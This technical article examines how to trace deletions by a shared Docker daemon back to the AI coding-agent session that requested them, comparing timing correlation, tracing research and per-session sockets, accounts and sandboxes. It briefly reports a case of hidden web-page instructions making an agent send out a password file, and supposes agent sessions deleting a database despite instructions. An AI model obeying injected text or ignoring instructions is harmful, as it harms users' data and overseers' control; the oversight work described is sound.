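The developer can see that B asked first, A asked for the same thing seven seconds later, and one job served both requests. The `source=env` field marks the session identifiers as claims, as `agent_evidence` does in Steele's records.

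Many programs store the current request in a thread-local variable. If a worker finishes A's job and takes B's without updating the variable, the daemon will log B's deletion under A. Storing the request number in the job itself avoids this. The numbers also have to stay unique when the daemon restarts, for example by including its start time, or there will be two requests numbered 812.

A daemon does some work without any request, such as trimming a log or clearing an expired cache entry. It should record the rule that started the work and leave the session field empty. If a request from session A pushed the cache over its limit and the daemon deleted a file to make room, it can also record that request, labeled as the trigger, so that nobody mistakes it for a request to delete the file.

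An object that outlasts the daemon's logs can't be traced by request number alone. If the daemon deletes its logs after 14 days, as Gradle's does by default, and a container restarts in its third month, the log for request 812 no longer exists. The container's own record therefore needs the caller's identity as well as the request number. Docker already lets clients attach labels to containers and volumes, so a harness could store the session identifier in a label. The label would survive a daemon restart, but the identifier would still be unverified.

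## Matching requests and effects by time

If a daemon doesn't copy request numbers into its log of effects, an investigator may have little more than timestamps to connect that log to the record of requests and their senders. Correlation by timing matches an effect, such as a deleted volume, to a request that arrived shortly before it. This requires no change to the daemon, and people already do it by hand when they compare a transcript with a log.

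The method has four steps.

1. Choose a window, meaning the longest delay to expect between a request and its effect.
2. Collect the requests that arrived within that window before the effect and could have caused an effect of that kind. A request to list volumes can't have deleted one.
3. Discard requests whose arguments don't fit, such as a request to delete a different volume.
4. If exactly one request remains, match it to the effect. Otherwise, abstain.

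If the client waits for the daemon to finish, as `docker volume rm` does, the start and end of the request make a better window than a fixed number of seconds, because the deletion has to happen between them. This doesn't work if the daemon responds before doing the work. The storage daemon described earlier deleted the folder `summer` 31 seconds after B's request and 24 seconds after A's, so an investigator using a three-second window would find neither request. If session C had requested its own cleanup two seconds before the deletion, step 4 would wrongly match the deletion to C.

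### How often an unrelated request falls in the window

Suppose compatible requests from other clients arrive at an average rate of λ per second, independently of each other and of the effect, and the window lasts w seconds. Divide the window into n slices so short that none is likely to contain more than one request. Each slice contains a request with probability λw/n, so all n slices are empty with probability (1 − λw/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λw). The probability that at least one unrelated request falls in the window is therefore:

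P = 1 − e^(−λw)

| Compatible requests per second | Window | Expected number in the window | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 s | 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 s | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 s | 0.01 | 1% |

Filtering by arguments reduces the rate, because λ counts only the requests that could have caused the effect. If a daemon receives two requests a second and only one in twenty deletes anything, λ for a deletion is 0.1 per second. A shorter window also helps, as long as it still includes the request that caused the effect.

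The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but agents' requests come in bursts. A harness usually sends nothing to Docker while the model is generating text, and then a single `docker compose down -v` sends many requests in quick succession. Some harnesses also run several commands at once.

Bursts alone don't necessarily make matching harder. Suppose another session sends 8,640 requests a day, an average of 0.1 per second, in 864 bursts of ten lasting 0.1 seconds each. For an effect at a random moment, a 0.1-second window would contain part of a burst only about 0.2 percent of the time, compared with the formula's 1 percent. But when two sessions work on the same project, their timing is correlated. If the developer tells both to clean up, or both restart their containers after the same test fails, their bursts coincide and nearly every window around an effect contains requests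 from both. The daily average doesn't reflect this overlap, so an investigator should count the compatible requests around the effect in question.

### From a model's response to the operating system

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use timing to connect a model's output with events on the machine. Their system reads the decrypted traffic between the harness and the model, and uses eBPF to record processes, file accesses and network connections. It combines three signals:

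- Lineage: the process that acted descends from the agent.
- Time: the action followed a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Arguments: a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the arguments of a system call.

Arguments, parent harness and timing are much stronger evidence together than separately. If a response contains `docker volume rm shop_pgdata`, and a process with those arguments starts under the same harness 200 milliseconds later, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A short time window works for a harness that runs commands immediately, but if the harness first asks the user for permission, the command may start much later.

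However, AgentSight has the same gap as Guardian Shell. To limit data, its kernel filter passes on only events from the agent and its descendants, so AgentSight could record B's `docker` command but not the daemon's deletion.

Zheng and colleagues found that their system slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9 percent over three tasks, each run three times with the system and three times without. In one of their three case studies, hidden instructions on a web page made an agent send out a password file. The system merged 521 events into 37, and a second model flagged the attack. In another, six agents worked on the same code, and 3,153 events remained after merging. Zheng and colleagues do not measure how many of the links between responses and actions were correct, so their statement that the signals "definitively establish causal relationships" goes beyond their evidence.

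### Why thread numbers fail with asynchronous work

Better measurements come from research on microservices, the small programs that together make up many large web applications. A service that receives a request often sends further requests to other services, and engineers want to know which incoming request caused which outgoing one. They can read this from the trace context if the programs pass one on. Otherwise, researchers have to infer it, which is much like inferring which request to a daemon caused which effect.

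Two earlier systems, vPath and DeepFlow, match each outgoing request to whatever the same thread received last. This works if a thread finishes one request before it takes the next, but many programs are asynchronous, meaning that a thread starts a slow operation and does other work until the result is ready.

| Time | What one thread does |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Receives A's request and starts a disk read for it |
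| 2 ms | Receives B's request while the disk is still working |
| 5 ms | Gets the data for A and sends a request to the database |

The database request belongs to A, but the thread received B's request last, so vPath and DeepFlow would match the database request to B. The method also fails if one thread hands a request to another, as in the storage daemon.

### Inferring pairs from their delays

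*TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024) works without thread numbers, but it needs the start and end time of every request and a description of which other services each service calls and in what order. It works in six steps.

1. For each incoming request, it lists the outgoing requests that could belong to it. These must start after the incoming request arrives, finish before its response leaves, and occur in the right order.
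2. It divides the incoming requests into small batches that share as few candidates as possible.
3. It estimates the usual delays, such as the time between receiving a request and sending the next one.
4. It scores each candidate by how typical its delays are.
5. For each batch, it looks for the set of matches with the highest total score, using each outgoing request only once.
6. It calculates the delays again from these matches and repeats steps 3 to 5.

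The delays in step 3 depend on which requests belong together, but their average is the same for every possible pairing, so we can calculate it before matching the requests. Suppose three requests arrive at 0, 2 and 7 milliseconds, an average of 3, and three leave at 5, 8 and 11, an average of 8. The average delay is 5 milliseconds, however we pair them. Pairing them in order gives delays of 5, 6 and 4 milliseconds, while swapping the first two outgoing requests gives 8, 3 and 4. If the service usually takes about the same time, pairing them in order is more likely to be right.

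TraceWeaver reconstructed 93 percent of traces correctly on test applications, compared with 70 percent for the best alternative. On data from the Chinese company Alibaba, its accuracy was between 80 and 99 percent. Both results need some qualification because thread numbers were missing from the Alibaba data and unusable in some of the test applications, so the thread-based method had to treat all requests there as the work of one thread. Alibaba had also kept only one request in 200, which made matching very easy, so Ashok and colleagues moved the recorded requests closer together to simulate a heavier load.

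TraceWeaver assumes that a service responds only after all the requests it sent have finished. This holds for a Docker daemon that deletes a volume before responding, but not for a storage daemon that returns "accepted" and deletes the folder half a minute later.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

CrossTrace, a system from Huawei, also scores candidates by their delays, but it matches the clearest cases first and removes them from the pool. *CrossTrace* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes under two seconds, while TraceWeaver's matching step takes 20 to 200 times as long. The system sets the window to four times the average delay, which covers about 98 percent of delays if they follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times.

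CrossTrace was tested on 10,000 requests that had run separately, with their times shifted so that they overlapped. With 250 to 500 requests in progress at once, it matched 98 percent correctly. With more than 1,000, it still matched over 90 percent in one service and 88 percent in another, about as well as TraceWeaver. Choosing the request closest in time, as a person reading two logs might, became much less accurate as the load rose.

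In about 60 percent of CrossTrace's errors, the correct candidate scored lower than the top one. This can happen when a request takes unusually long and another request fits the usual pattern better. Phan and colleagues conclude that their accuracy is close to the upper limit, because most of the remaining errors come from requests with nearly identical timing.

The thread-based systems did worse in *ChainScope*, a study that Hong, Castellano and colleagues (2026) presented at the networking conference CoNEXT. The researchers sent 100,000 requests under heavy load through a web server and a proxy. DeepFlow completely reconstructed 21 percent of the traces and Beyla, a similar tool, 90 percent. The researchers' own system, also called ChainScope, reconstructed all of them. DeepFlow and Beyla both did much better with fewer requests, so they may have missed events under load or misread asynchronous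 work. On a hotel booking application whose services pass requests between threads, DeepFlow produced no complete traces. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nahida*, had already found workloads in which DeepFlow tracked no request from end to end.

ChainScope links services by writing a trace identifier into the network packets rather than inferring the connections between them. Within each service, it relies on the way the program handles requests. Hong and colleagues attribute the perfect score mainly to the web server and proxy behaving exactly as their method assumes. Data sent through a local Unix socket has no packet header to carry the identifier, so this version would not cover the Docker socket.

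### Why 90 percent accuracy may not be enough

Ashok and colleagues argue that approximate traces can be useful because many questions concern groups of requests and don't require every trace to be correct. For example, an engineer may want to know which service is responsible for the slowest 5 percent of requests. If one service is usually the cause, its delays will probably stand out even when a tenth of the links are wrong.

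A developer who lost a database needs to know which session requested that particular deletion. At 90 percent accuracy, a log of 1,000 deletions would list the wrong session for 100 of them, with nothing to show which ones. Errors would also be more common in disputed cases, where accuracy could be well below the average. Disputes are unlikely when only one session was active, which is also when matching is easy. They are more likely when two sessions sent similar requests at nearly the same time, which makes matching hard.

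TraceWeaver calculates a confidence score for each service, and the score had a correlation of 0.89 with TraceWeaver's accuracy. The score can help an engineer decide which service to modify to pass on a trace context. But because it doesn't apply to individual links, the developer can't use it to decide whether to trust the name beside shop_pgdata.

Returning several candidates is more useful than returning only one. When CrossTrace did this, its candidates included the correct match more than 95 percent of the time. The number of stored spans rose by about 10 percent for one service and 20 percent for the other. TraceWeaver also did much better when the correct match only had to be among its five best candidates. A developer with two or three candidate sessions can read their transcripts to find the right one.

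### Measuring the cost of abstention

*MARS* (2026) includes a test of abstention on industrial controllers, the computers that operate factory machinery. Several programs on such a controller can change the same variable, and the controller does not record which one did. The researchers ran a copy of the controller alongside the real one and recorded which programs were active on the copy during the control cycle in which a variable changed and the cycles immediately before and after it. Their system named the program if only one was active and reported the result as ambiguous if several were.

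| Programs running | Correct name | Ambiguous | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 46 of 50 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 41 of 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 35 of 50 | 15 | 0 |

As more programs ran, the system named fewer of them but made no errors. Zero errors in 200 tests could still mean a true error rate of up to about 1.5 percent, and *MARS* does not claim a guarantee.

In a second test, the researchers shifted the copy's records by random amounts. With shifts of up to five cycles in either direction, the number of correct names fell from 140 to 76 out of 150. Another 24 results were ambiguous, and in 50 cases the system found no candidate. A wider window would have recovered some of these but also let in more unrelated programs.

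An ambiguous result can still answer some questions. If none of the candidate programs had permission to change the variable, one of them broke the rules, even if nobody can tell which. Similarly, if the developer had told sessions A and B to leave volumes alone, and nobody else could have sent the request that deleted shop_pgdata, the developer knows that one of the sessions ignored the instruction before finding out which.

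### ExecWeave's single-candidate rule

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents. The system, whose source code is public, records what an agent reports and, separately, what happens on the machine. An optional component then connects each command in the agent's records to the process that ran it. This helps establish one of the four links, the one between a client process and an agent session.

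The search begins when the agent's record shows the command, and ends at the earliest of three times: after three seconds by default, when the tool call returns a result, or when the next command appears. Within that period, ExecWeave looks for processes that start or load a new program. A process is compatible if its program name, the beginning of its command line or its arguments match the command. The rule for choosing is:

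φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and φ(s) = ⊥ otherwise

Here s is the command, K(s) is the set of compatible processes, and ⊥ means abstention. If the set contains exactly one process, r, ExecWeave links the command to it. ExecWeave scores each link between 0.80 and 0.95 according to the type of evidence, but never uses the score to choose between two candidates. Two labels mark each link as inferred and not causal.

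Suppose two subagents run `docker volume rm shop_pgdata` at almost the same moment. If both processes fall within the search period for one of the commands, ExecWeave leaves that command unlinked. It does so even if one process started 5 milliseconds after the command and the other 50.

Wong and Chen tested the rule with negative controls, which are cases designed to reveal whether a method makes false links. They created artificial event streams with known correct answers and compared the rule with a version that always chose the nearest compatible process.

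| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Several compatible processes are in the record | The rule abstains, while the nearest-process version creates false links |
| The true process is missing and one other compatible process remains | The rule can link the command to the wrong process |

They report these results as outcomes, without error rates, because they wanted to check the rule's behavior, not measure its accuracy. A simpler rule that compared only the program's path did just as well on the same tests, so there is no evidence yet that the more elaborate matching helps.

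ExecWeave also ran once with AutoGen, a real agent framework, and a model on the same machine. The system connected all three references in the agents' records to the correct process. But those records already referred to the process, so the run did not test matching by time.

### When the true request is missing

In the second control, a single candidate remains only because the record is incomplete. Wong and Chen call this "false uniqueness". Abstention can't prevent this error, because the rule can't detect that anything is missing.

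Their own collector can easily miss a short-lived command. It checks the running processes at regular intervals, so it does not record a process that starts and ends between two checks. They measured this with 30 runs for each combination of process lifetime and time between checks.

| Typical lifetime of the process | Time between checks | Runs in which the collector recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
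| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

A collector that checks twice a second would therefore miss a quarter-second `docker` command more often than not. Three test programs that used many files and processes also took between 62 and 409 percent longer with the collector running. Monitors that record kernel events avoid the gaps between checks, but they can lose events when the machine is busy.

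A simple model shows how missing evidence leads to wrong names. Let m be the probability that the true request is missing from the record, and let μ be the expected number of other compatible requests in the window, which is λw in the earlier formula. If the other requests arrive independently, the window contains exactly one of them with probability μe^(−μ). A wrong unique match needs the true request to be missing and exactly one other to be present, so:

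P(wrong unique match) = m × μe^(−μ)

If the true request goes unrecorded 10 percent of the time and each window contains one other request on average, this gives 0.1 × 0.368, or about 3.7 percent.

| True request | Other compatible requests | Decision | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | None | Correct match | 33.1% |
| Recorded | One or more | Abstain | 56.9% |
| Missing | None | Abstain | 3.7% |
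| Missing | One | Wrong match | 3.7% |
| Missing | Two or more | Abstain | 2.6% |

The rule gives a name in only 36.8 percent of cases, and it gives a wrong name in 3.7 percent of all cases, so about one in ten of the names it gives is wrong. With 0.1 other requests per window instead of one, wrong matches fall to 0.9 percent of all cases, or about one in 90 of the names given. A busy machine has more other requests in each window, and the monitor is likely to lose more events. Both increase the share of wrong names.

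An investigator can reduce the risk of a wrong match by checking whether the record is complete. If the daemon numbers its requests, a missing number means the record has a gap. Many monitors also count the events they drop. If anything is missing from the time window, the investigator should record "unknown" even if only one candidate remains.

Since the study, ExecWeave has added a method that doesn't depend on timing. In version 1.0.2, published in late November 2026, a launcher on Linux can start each shell command in its own cgroup and record which tool call the cgroup belongs to. A monitor then assigns events to calls by cgroup number. According to ExecWeave's documentation, if one call starts a daemon that later does work for another call, that work is still assigned to the call that started the daemon, unless the user sets up a special form of delegation. Deletions by a Docker daemon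 that started with the machine would not be assigned to any call.

### Applying the method to the deleted volume

Suppose debug logging was on when the developer lost shop_pgdata, and that other records have already connected each request to its session. With invented times, the records might look like this:

| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| 16:20:14.310 | Session A's request to delete shop_pgdata, with force |
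| 16:20:14.420 | Session B's request to delete shop_pgdata, without force |
| 16:20:14.455 | Docker's event for the removal of shop_pgdata |

Both requests fall within a half-second window and concern the same volume. They differ in the `force` option, but the event doesn't record whether the removal was forced, so comparing the arguments can't show which request caused it. The rule therefore makes no attribution, and the candidate set is A and B.

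Choosing the nearest request would select B, whose request came only 35 milliseconds before the event. But deleting a large database can take a while. If Docker took 145 milliseconds to delete the files for A, B's request arrived during that deletion.

The daemon's responses may show which candidate deleted the volume. Because B did not use `force`, a 204 response would show that B deleted it, even if other requests are missing from the log. A 404 or 409 response would rule B out.

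That would leave A as the only candidate, but the evidence against A is weaker because A's success response doesn't show that A deleted anything. If a cleanup script deleted the volume just before A's request and the script's request is missing from the log, naming A would be a case of false uniqueness. Before naming A, the developer should check that the daemon's log has no gap around 16:20:14.

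If neither session had used `force`, the one that deleted the volume would have received 204 and the other an error. If both had used it, both could have received 204, and neither the responses nor the times would separate them. The log entry should then keep both candidates and state the method:

`volume=shop_pgdata action=removed session=unknown candidates=A,B method=timing window=0.5s`

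## Giving each session its own socket, account or daemon

The log entry for shop_pgdata lists two candidates because sessions A and B sent their requests through the same socket, as the same user, to the same daemon. If each session had a channel that nothing else could reach, the channel would identify the session, with no need to look up a process or compare times. The channel can be a socket, a user account or a daemon.

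The condition can be stated exactly. Let S(c, t) be the set of sessions, scheduled jobs and people that could use channel c at time t. A request that arrives through c at time t has S(c, t) as its candidate set, so the channel identifies session B if

S(c, t) = {B}

and a record of this still exists when someone asks. The first part fails if the developer also uses B's socket from another terminal. The second fails if a launcher deletes B's socket, gives the same path to session D a week later and keeps no dated list. The launcher should therefore log the channel, the session identifier and the start time before the session begins, add the end time afterwards, and never reuse a name.

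### The alternatives to SO_PEERCGROUP

Kernel developers argued about this in March 2014, when Simo Sorce wanted the SSSD daemon to recognize which container was calling it. Lutomirski offered three alternatives to a new socket option:

1. Docker could put containers in user namespaces, and SSSD could then tell them apart by the user number in `SCM_CREDENTIALS`.
2. SSSD could look up the client's namespaces in `/proc/PID/ns`.
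3. SSSD could rely on whatever had set up the connection between the container and the daemon.

Sorce replied that he had no control over the user IDs in a container and couldn't make Docker adopt user namespaces. The lookup in `/proc` had the problem with reused process IDs that he was trying to avoid. The connection was a Unix socket mounted into the container's file system, and he knew of no reliable way to get the peer's namespace. Lutomirski answered that he should give each container its own Unix socket.

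Sorce thought separate sockets would be impractical with hundreds of containers, but Lutomirski replied that sockets use few resources. Tim Hockin of Google conceded that they might be inconvenient and unclean, but considered them practical because they worked on every existing kernel. Corbet (2014) reported in *SO_PEERCGROUP* that people dismissed the idea as messy and inelegant, but that nobody said it wouldn't work.

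Sorce's objections are weaker for agent sessions because he had to identify containers that other people had configured, whereas a launcher that starts A and B can assign their sockets and user numbers. Lutomirski commented under Corbet's article that the container manager and the program identifying its processes have to coordinate somehow. Here, the launcher's dated list provides that coordination.

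### A socket per session and a proxy that logs its name

The Docker daemon can listen on several sockets, but its request log has no field for the socket that a request came through. A proxy can add one. HAProxy, a widely used open-source proxy, lets an administrator name each socket it listens on:

`bind /run/agents/a/docker.sock name session-A`

`bind /run/agents/b/docker.sock name session-B`

In the forum thread *Custom log socket bind name*, a user wanted to log socket names to distinguish traffic from different origins but found no simple way to do it. A later change to HAProxy, *MINOR*, added `so_name`, which returns the name of the socket in use. If each session has its own socket, the proxy can log that socket's name with each request's method, address and response code.

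The harness sets the `DOCKER_HOST` environment variable to send B's commands to B's socket. Tecnativa's *Docker Socket Proxy* puts HAProxy in front of Docker's socket to block dangerous requests, so adding named sockets would take only a modest configuration change. *Docker Proxy* (2026) can log Docker's requests and responses and is meant for forwarding into containers, but according to its description, it is alpha software that nobody should rely on.

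The proxy's log provides one of the four links, from request to connection. It also maps the connection directly to the session, so the trace still works if the client process has exited or its process ID has been reused. The log doesn't identify the process or the tool call, and it doesn't link an effect to the request that caused it.

`DOCKER_HOST` can go stale in an editor's terminal, just as a session identifier can. `sudo` usually discards it, and `docker` then falls back to the machine's main socket. If the developer's account can still open that socket, the request bypasses the proxy and can't be traced to a session. Running each session in a container, with only its own socket mounted at Docker's usual path, avoids both problems. Tecnativa warns that access to Docker can still give root access to the host, so this separation works for ordinary use but not against a session that deliberately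 tries to escape.

### An account per session

If the launcher runs session A as user 2001 and session B as user 2002, the user ID distinguishes them. A daemon can get this ID from the socket even after the client has exited. Child processes inherit it, including those whose original parent has exited.

This reliably links the connection to the session, again without looking up the client process. The daemon still has to log the user number with each request, which Docker doesn't do, and connect the request to its effect. If B runs its command through `sudo`, the daemon receives user number 0 instead.

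Accounts also help with services other than Docker. PostgreSQL can use the local user number to decide which database role a client may have, so each session can have its own role. Files that B creates belong to user 2002, which is evidence of their origin until someone deletes them or changes their owner.

Lutomirski's first alternative would have used user namespaces to produce distinct user IDs. Corbet reports that other developers doubted whether the namespaces were secure and mature enough. Eric Biederman, who developed them, found it strange to write more kernel patches to avoid a feature that was "99% of the way to solving their problem". Ordinary accounts don't need user namespaces, but they make shared work awkward.

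The developer, A and B all need to edit the same project. By default, a file that A creates belongs to UID 2001, and the developer may be unable to change it. A shared group and suitable default permissions can fix this, but Git also refuses by default to work in a repository that another user owns, so each account needs an exception. Each account also has its own home directory, with separate settings, logins and package caches.

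Someone has to create and remove the accounts. systemd can assign temporary user IDs automatically, from 61184 to 65519, but it recycles them. A file that B left behind may later appear to belong to another session, so the launcher's list needs to record each session's user ID and when the session held it.

### A command that does the work itself

If a command runs without a daemon, the trace has no socket to go through. When session B runs `podman volume rm shop_pgdata` on Linux, Podman deletes the volume in its own process or a child, so there is no request to match or peer to identify. An audit rule on the volume's directory can connect the deletion directly to the process that caused it, which replaces the first three links.

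Podman's processes inherit the login UID, but sessions A and B have the same one, so an investigator still needs the process lineage, a cgroup for each session or a session variable to tell them apart. With Podman, these markers apply to the process that deletes the volume, so a monitor with one cgroup per run can record the deletion under B. With Docker, the same monitor would have lost the trace at the socket.

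Background containers are harder to trace because their monitoring process outlives the `podman` command and gets a new parent, and Podman usually moves the container to its own cgroup. Podman can also run as a service with a Docker-compatible socket, which Compose may use, and on a Mac the `podman` command contacts a virtual machine. In those cases, a daemon or relay again handles the request.

Some other tools have a similar option, such as `gradle --no-daemon`. It uses a process that exits after the build, so session B can't inherit a daemon from session A, but each build has to start Java again.

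### A private daemon per session

If only session B can send requests to a daemon, everything the daemon does on request comes from a request by B. This holds even if the daemon answers early, merges two jobs or restarts a container two weeks later. An investigator can trace the effect to the session without securing any of the four links separately. It may still be unclear which of B's requests caused the effect, but the investigator only has to search B's transcript.

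Running a separate copy of a small daemon for each session adds little overhead. `tmux -L session-B` starts a separate tmux server, and each session can have its own `ssh-agent`. A separate Gradle home directory gives a session its own build daemons, but by default Gradle then has to download the project's dependencies again.

Docker can run a second daemon inside a container, but that container usually has to be privileged. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for coding agents, instead uses microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own Linux kernels. According to Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026), each agent session gets its own microVM with a private Docker daemon.

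The current documentation confirms that the daemon is private, but not that each session gets its own. Docker's *Isolation layers* says that every sandbox runs its own Docker Engine and that the agent has no path to the one on the host. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* describes the same arrangement. But a sandbox persists after the agent exits, and Docker's *Usage* says that running `sbx run claude ~/shop` a second time reconnects to it. So by default, successive sessions in the same directory share a daemon.

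Giving a session its own sandbox name, as in `sbx run --name session-B claude ~/shop`, creates a separate sandbox. The `--rm` option in Docker's *sbx run* removes a sandbox when the agent exits, which prevents later sessions from reusing it. But removal also deletes the private daemon's records and the agent's history, so the developer would know that only session B could have requested an action but would have no records left to examine. It is safer to leave out `--rm`, copy the transcript and logs to the host, and then remove the sandbox.

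Docker's audit records for sandboxes survive removal, but only users with a particular license and an enforced organization policy generate them. Docker never deletes the local files and keeps cloud copies for 90 days. Three fields in Docker's *Audit record reference* look as though they might identify the session:

| Field | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| `agent` | The kind of agent, such as `claude` |
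| `sandbox_id` | The sandbox, including after a restart |
| `audit_session_id` | One run of the daemon that manages the sandboxes |

Only `sandbox_id` can lead to the agent session, and only if each session has its own sandbox. In Docker's sample, its value is `my-sandbox`, which looks like a name. By default, Docker's *sbx create* names a sandbox after the agent and directory, so successive sandboxes for the shop could all be called `claude-shop`. A launcher should therefore give each sandbox a new name. The listed actions include network access, file mounts and tool calls, but not volume deletions by the daemon inside a sandbox.

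### What a private Docker daemon costs

By default, each sandbox's memory limit is half of the host's memory, but at least 512 MiB and at most 32 GiB. On a laptop with 32 GiB, the limits for A, B and C would add up to 48 GiB. The sandboxes don't reserve this memory, and the developer can lower the limits, but three busy sessions could still run the machine short of memory.

Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) gives build times for one real project, a 354-page blog. The build took 1 minute 44.62 seconds on the host and 1 minute 28.58 seconds in a sandbox. The author, a member of Docker's Captain program, attributes the difference to normal variation. Virtualization seems to have added little time to this build.

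The test used `--no-cache`, however, so neither build could reuse earlier work. On the host, a repeated build can often reuse most of its layers, the stored results of each step. A new sandbox has no layers to reuse, and according to Docker's *Architecture*, sandboxes don't share images or layers, so each one also needs disk space for its own copies. If ten new sandboxes each had to repeat the 88.58-second build, the builds would take almost 15 minutes in total. A saved template can preserve installed tools, but not Docker's store of images and layers.

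Docker gives the start-up time only as "seconds". According to the blog test, this delay hardly matters for a session of several hours but adds up for dozens of short-lived sandboxes a minute. There was also a compatibility problem on an Apple computer, where one dependency expected 4 KB memory pages but the sandbox used 16 KB. Finding the cause took 30 minutes.

*Architecture* says that sandboxes use more resources in exchange for isolation, which is more believable than the claim in *Why MicroVMs* that there is no trade-off. If tracing is the only aim, a socket and a proxy can do it with far fewer resources. A private daemon makes more sense if the developer also wants to stop one session from deleting another's data.

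### Subagents and services that sessions have to share

Two subagents within session B normally share its account and daemon, so neither the account nor the daemon can show which subagent acted. The harness could give each subagent a different socket by setting `DOCKER_HOST` separately for its commands. Giving each a private daemon would often prevent them from working together, because one subagent may have to test containers that another has built. A request still needs its own identifier to be traced to a particular tool call.

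Some services must be shared by the whole machine. There is one system-wide systemd and one database of installed packages, and two sessions may need to change the same live database. Giving each session a private copy would separate their work as well as their records. Here the sessions need separate accounts or a proxy with separate sockets, and the shared service still has to link each request to its effect.

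Docker's sandboxes have several such shared parts. Local MCP servers run on the host, outside the microVM, and use the host's Docker daemon if they need containers. Sandboxes also forward the host's `ssh-agent` by default, so A and B may present the same key to a remote server. If both sandboxes mount the same project directory, the sessions can overwrite each other's files. With the `--clone` option, each session works on its own Git clone, and the developer fetches that session's commits through a remote named after the sandbox.

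A private daemon doesn't change what a hosting company receives when sessions A and B use the same key. It can help locally, because sandbox traffic passes through a proxy on the host machine. The log described in Docker's *Monitoring policies* lists the sandbox, the host it contacted, the time of the last contact and the number of contacts, and *sbx policy log* can filter these entries by sandbox. If only B contacted the hosting company, and nobody outside the sandboxes used the key, B must have sent the delete request. If A contacted the company 12 times and B contacted it 9 times, the log doesn't show which of them sent the request.

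If a policy requires approval of individual HTTP requests, Docker's audit records are more precise because they include the method and path. An entry for `DELETE /volumes/shop-test` would be good evidence if it also had a sandbox identifier, but Docker's sample record of an approved request identifies the agent only by type. The method and path are less useful with GraphQL, a style of API that Railway uses, because reading and deleting can both be POST requests to the same path. The operation is in the body, which the audit records leave out.

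### The deleted volume with separate sockets and with separate daemons

Suppose A and B had used separate sockets, and only the proxy could open Docker's main socket. With invented times, the proxy's log might contain:

`16:20:14.310 session-A DELETE /volumes/shop_pgdata?force=1 204`

`16:20:14.420 session-B DELETE /volumes/shop_pgdata 404`

The developer can match both requests to their sessions without process numbers or environment variables. As before, B's 404 response rules out B, and A's success alone doesn't prove that A deleted the volume. But a cleanup script would also have had to go through the proxy, so if the log is complete and contains no other request that could have removed the volume, A deleted it.

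If both sessions had used `force`, separate sockets alone would not show which session deleted the volume. A purpose-built proxy could handle deletions one at a time and check before each whether the volume existed. If it existed before A's request but not before B's, A's request removed it. This matches the deletion to the request that caused it, but makes some requests wait.

With separate sandboxes, A and B would each have their own Docker daemon and could each create a volume called shop_pgdata. A's `docker compose down -v` would delete only A's copy, and B's `docker volume rm shop_pgdata` would delete only B's. Neither command would affect the developer's own database, which is managed by the host's Docker daemon. Each session would have to load its own test data first, but if a copy disappeared, only one session would need investigating.

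If the developer had instead started both sessions with `sbx run claude ~/shop`, the sessions would have shared one sandbox and one daemon, and either session could again have been responsible for the daemon's volume.
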